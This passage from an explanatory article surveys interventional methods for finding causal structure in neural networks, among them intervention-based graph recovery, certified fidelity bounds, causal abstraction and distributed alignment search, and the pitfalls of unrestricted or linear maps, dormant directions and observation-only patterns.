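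The algorithm has two steps:

1. Overwrite each variable alone and draw an arrow to every variable whose distribution changes. Wherever a sequence of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow between them.
2. For each arrow A → B, overwrite all the other candidate causes of B, then overwrite A as well. Delete the arrow if the second change has no effect on B.

Mazaheri and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole graph, including the direction of every edge, whereas PC can at best return an equivalence class. The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, and some interventions overwrite almost all the variables at once.

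A second version limits how many variables the researcher may overwrite together. If only one can be overwritten at a time, the chain A → B → C gives the same results as the chain with an extra arrow from A to C. To tell such graphs apart, the limit must exceed the number of variables needed to block all directed paths between any pair not joined by an arrow. That number is two in the XOR network, where H1 and H2 block the paths from X1 to Y, so the researcher must be able to overwrite three variables together. In a fully connected network, the limit must exceed the width of a layer.

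The proofs that the algorithm finds the graph do not rely on noise, so they also cover noiseless variables. They need only the new assumption and the fact that, in every structural causal model, overwriting a variable can affect only what is downstream of it. A separate analysis of linear models does assume that every variable has a noise term with variance 1. An optional final step uses partial correlations to delete surplus arrows, which on a noiseless network would again mean dividing zero by zero.

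The theory allows only one fixed intervention per variable, so whether the XOR network meets the assumption depends on the chosen values. Suppose the interventions are X1 = 1, X2 = 1, H1 = 1 and H2 = 0. The first step finds the six true arrows plus X1 → Y and X2 → Y, and the second step deletes those two.

If every intervention sets its variable to 0, holding X2 at 0 hides the effect of X1 on H2, and the algorithm deletes that true arrow. If the algorithm tests the hidden units as causes of Y before it tests the inputs, it also deletes both true arrows into Y and keeps the two false ones. Zero is a common choice in work on neural networks, but a researcher can try several values.

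Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on random linear graphs with 10 variables, about 25 edges and Gaussian noise. When interventions shifted a variable's mean by ten standard deviations of the noise, the unrestricted version differed from the true graph by about four edges. In tests with cancelling paths, two methods that rely partly on independence tests got about 15 to 19 edges wrong. With weak interventions or weak effects, a method that found the skeleton with PC and used interventions only to orient the edges did as well or better. In a noiseless network, weak interventions and effects are not a problem, because any change larger than the rounding error is detectable.

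### How many interventions are enough

Each comparison of two runs is exact, but claims about a large network's average behaviour rest on samples, because nobody can run it on every input with every possible intervention. Asiaee adds confidence bounds to these claims. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these bounds remain valid if a researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

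In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. For each test, Asiaee drew two images and selected each retained unit with probability p, then copied the selected units' activations from one image's run to the other's in both the full and the smaller network. Fidelity is the proportion of tests in which the two networks then made the same prediction.

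The best version kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. With p = 0.1, its estimated fidelity was 0.990, and 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 under a simpler bound. With p = 0.5, estimated fidelity fell to 0.689, and none of the smaller networks could be certified at 0.90. Swapping half the units creates mixtures of activations that are less like those from any real image, so a claim that a smaller network is faithful has to specify the kind of intervention.

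A second experiment used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Asiaee altered the prompts to disrupt this behaviour, then restored the original activations of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Restoring 13 of the model's 144 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the original behaviour, and restoring three recovered 96.4%. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests for the 13 heads and 110 for the three.

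These bounds show how reliably a score has been estimated. Asiaee notes that they do not establish whether the score measures the right thing or whether the proposed explanation describes the network's causal structure.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) choose interventions to decide between all the candidate models that fit the recorded data. Their method repeatedly runs an intervention on which some of the candidates disagree and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the original candidates included a correct model, the remaining models are right about all those interventions, including any that were never run.

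One intervention is enough to distinguish the two formulas that fit the XOR network's data, Y = H1 − 2·H2 and Y = H1·(2 − H1). Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more observational data cannot replace the intervention. Any method that chooses between such candidates from observation alone must be wrong for at least one network that fits the data.

Their experiment used images with three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits, and otherwise it selects the right one. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, ink colour matched the digit's numerical size, so a network could learn to rely on either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks gave a different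 answer from the shape-based rule 26% of the time.

Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited 18 networks on 10 images each. For the 15 networks that the candidate models were designed to describe, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, each recolouring or replacing a digit. A correct model was among the candidates for 96% of these images, and every certificate for them held when the researchers checked all the permitted interventions.

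The other three networks had an extra route for the first digit that bypassed the unit the candidates relied on. Overwriting that unit had no effect, but the candidates all wrongly predicted the same change, so the method had no basis for selecting that test. When the permitted interventions included this unit, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit produced an invalid certificate without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. A researcher should therefore also run some interventions on which the candidates agree.

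### Choosing what to overwrite

Overwriting units shows what effects they have, but not which combinations of them make useful variables. In 2018, Michael Harradon, Jeff Druce and Brian Ruttenberg made an early attempt to build a causal model from learned concepts. They trained autoencoders to extract concepts from the activations of image classifiers, intervened on the concepts and fitted the model to explain the classifications. Later researchers have often started instead with a proposed algorithm and looked for where a network might implement it.

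Geiger and colleagues describe this approach as causal abstraction. A map translates groups of activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the algorithm.

For the XOR network, a simple algorithm counts the ones in the input and outputs 1 if the count is 1. The hidden pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) translate to counts of 0, 1 and 2. To change the count, we overwrite both hidden units together, and the output then always matches the algorithm's. These interventions never create an unreachable pair, because Geiger and colleagues' definition allows the map to leave such pairs untranslated. But we can't tell from the algorithm whether Y uses H2.

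*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions may not show which part of the network represents each variable. Specifying a separate group of units for each variable adds that information, but the researcher still has to choose the groups.

### The objection from unrestricted maps

Researchers often search automatically for the map between activations and the algorithm's variables. One method, distributed alignment search, learns an invertible transformation of a layer's activations into new coordinates. The transformation is trained so that swapping one coordinate between two runs has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

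Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in each layer;
- each layer has activations that can lead to every possible output;
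- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, just as a language-model unit with a different value on every prompt identifies the prompt. This property made the independence tests fail, and it also gives an unrestricted map enough information to imitate any algorithm. The XOR network violates this assumption because inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden activations. An algorithm that stores X1 and later compares it with X2 therefore cannot be matched to the network's hidden layer.

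The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible transformations to match a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John to untrained language models, with accuracy close to 100%. These models could not perform the task, so they did not even meet the theorem's last assumption. Much of the apparent mechanism must have come from the transformation.

One reply is to require that the map work on new cases. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible transformation failed on the new names. Another is to restrict the map to linear transformations, which came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. But this restriction is justified only if the network represents the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information is not linearly represented.

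Linear maps can also create false explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added unit that records whether a noun is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the next verb. Another direction in the same layer controls whether that verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the researcher swaps activations along the diagonal between these two directions. If two sentences differ by 2 in the gender direction and not at all in number, the swap moves the number direction by 1. The intervention has carried information from one direction to the other, so a large enough difference in gender can change "is" to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, but the intervention created that effect. The researchers used linear maps to find such features in real models, on tasks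 involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

In the imagined model, simpler interventions reveal the error. Overwriting the gender unit alone does not affect the verb, and overwriting the number direction changes the verb regardless of gender. A real model may not contain a unit that is so clearly inactive, which would make the false feature harder to recognise.

### Interventions that activate unused behaviour

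An intervention can also produce an effect through a path that the network never uses. Overwriting an always-zero unit with a nonzero value can do this, as can adding noise after the ReLU. Patching prevents this particular mistake because the only value it can copy for that unit is zero.

Patching along a combination of units is less safe. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors warned in 2024 that it can activate a dormant direction, one that stays at zero on ordinary inputs but affects the output when an intervention changes it. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that using directions that normally have no effect does not necessarily make an intervention misleading.

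In the XOR network, setting H1 = 0 and H2 = 1 creates an unnatural state, but it correctly shows that the output unit receives H2. The resulting output, Y = −2, would be misleading as evidence about typical outputs, since Y never takes that value in normal use. Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on whether the claim is about the network's wiring or its behaviour on real inputs.

For claims about behaviour, researchers can overwrite groups of units together, as in the counting algorithm, or check whether an effect persists under a milder intervention. Neither precaution is possible for H2 → Y, because every intervention that reveals this arrow puts the network in a state outside its normal ones.

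### What observation still offers

Recording activations takes much less compute than intervening on them. Running a language model once on each of 10,000 prompts gives data on all 1,225 pairs among 50 units. Overwriting each unit once on every prompt takes another 500,000 runs, and overwriting every pair takes 12.25 million. Researchers can use correlations or joint activity to select candidates, then intervene only on those. This selection may miss real causes, such as X1 in the XOR network with fair bits.

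Patterns found by observation need this second step even when they look convincing. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that do intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these vectors that resembled a systematic search through a graph. Aswal and colleagues found the same patterns in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them.

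They then removed the vectors from one of the reasoning models, Coconut. Its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Removal alone can underestimate a component's influence, because a network may reach the same answer another way. The researchers therefore also patched the vectors into runs on different prompts. On the graph task this restored none of the original behaviour, which confirms that the search-like pattern was poor evidence of how the model solved the task.

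Mazaheri and colleagues recommend independence-based methods for much of environmental and social science, where interventions are often impossible or unethical. Intervening on a neural network's activations is sometimes impossible too. A researcher who has only a file of saved activations cannot intervene on the network, and users of a commercial model can usually choose its inputs but not change its activations. Those users can still find out which inputs affect the output, as PC did when the data contained only X1, X2 and Y.
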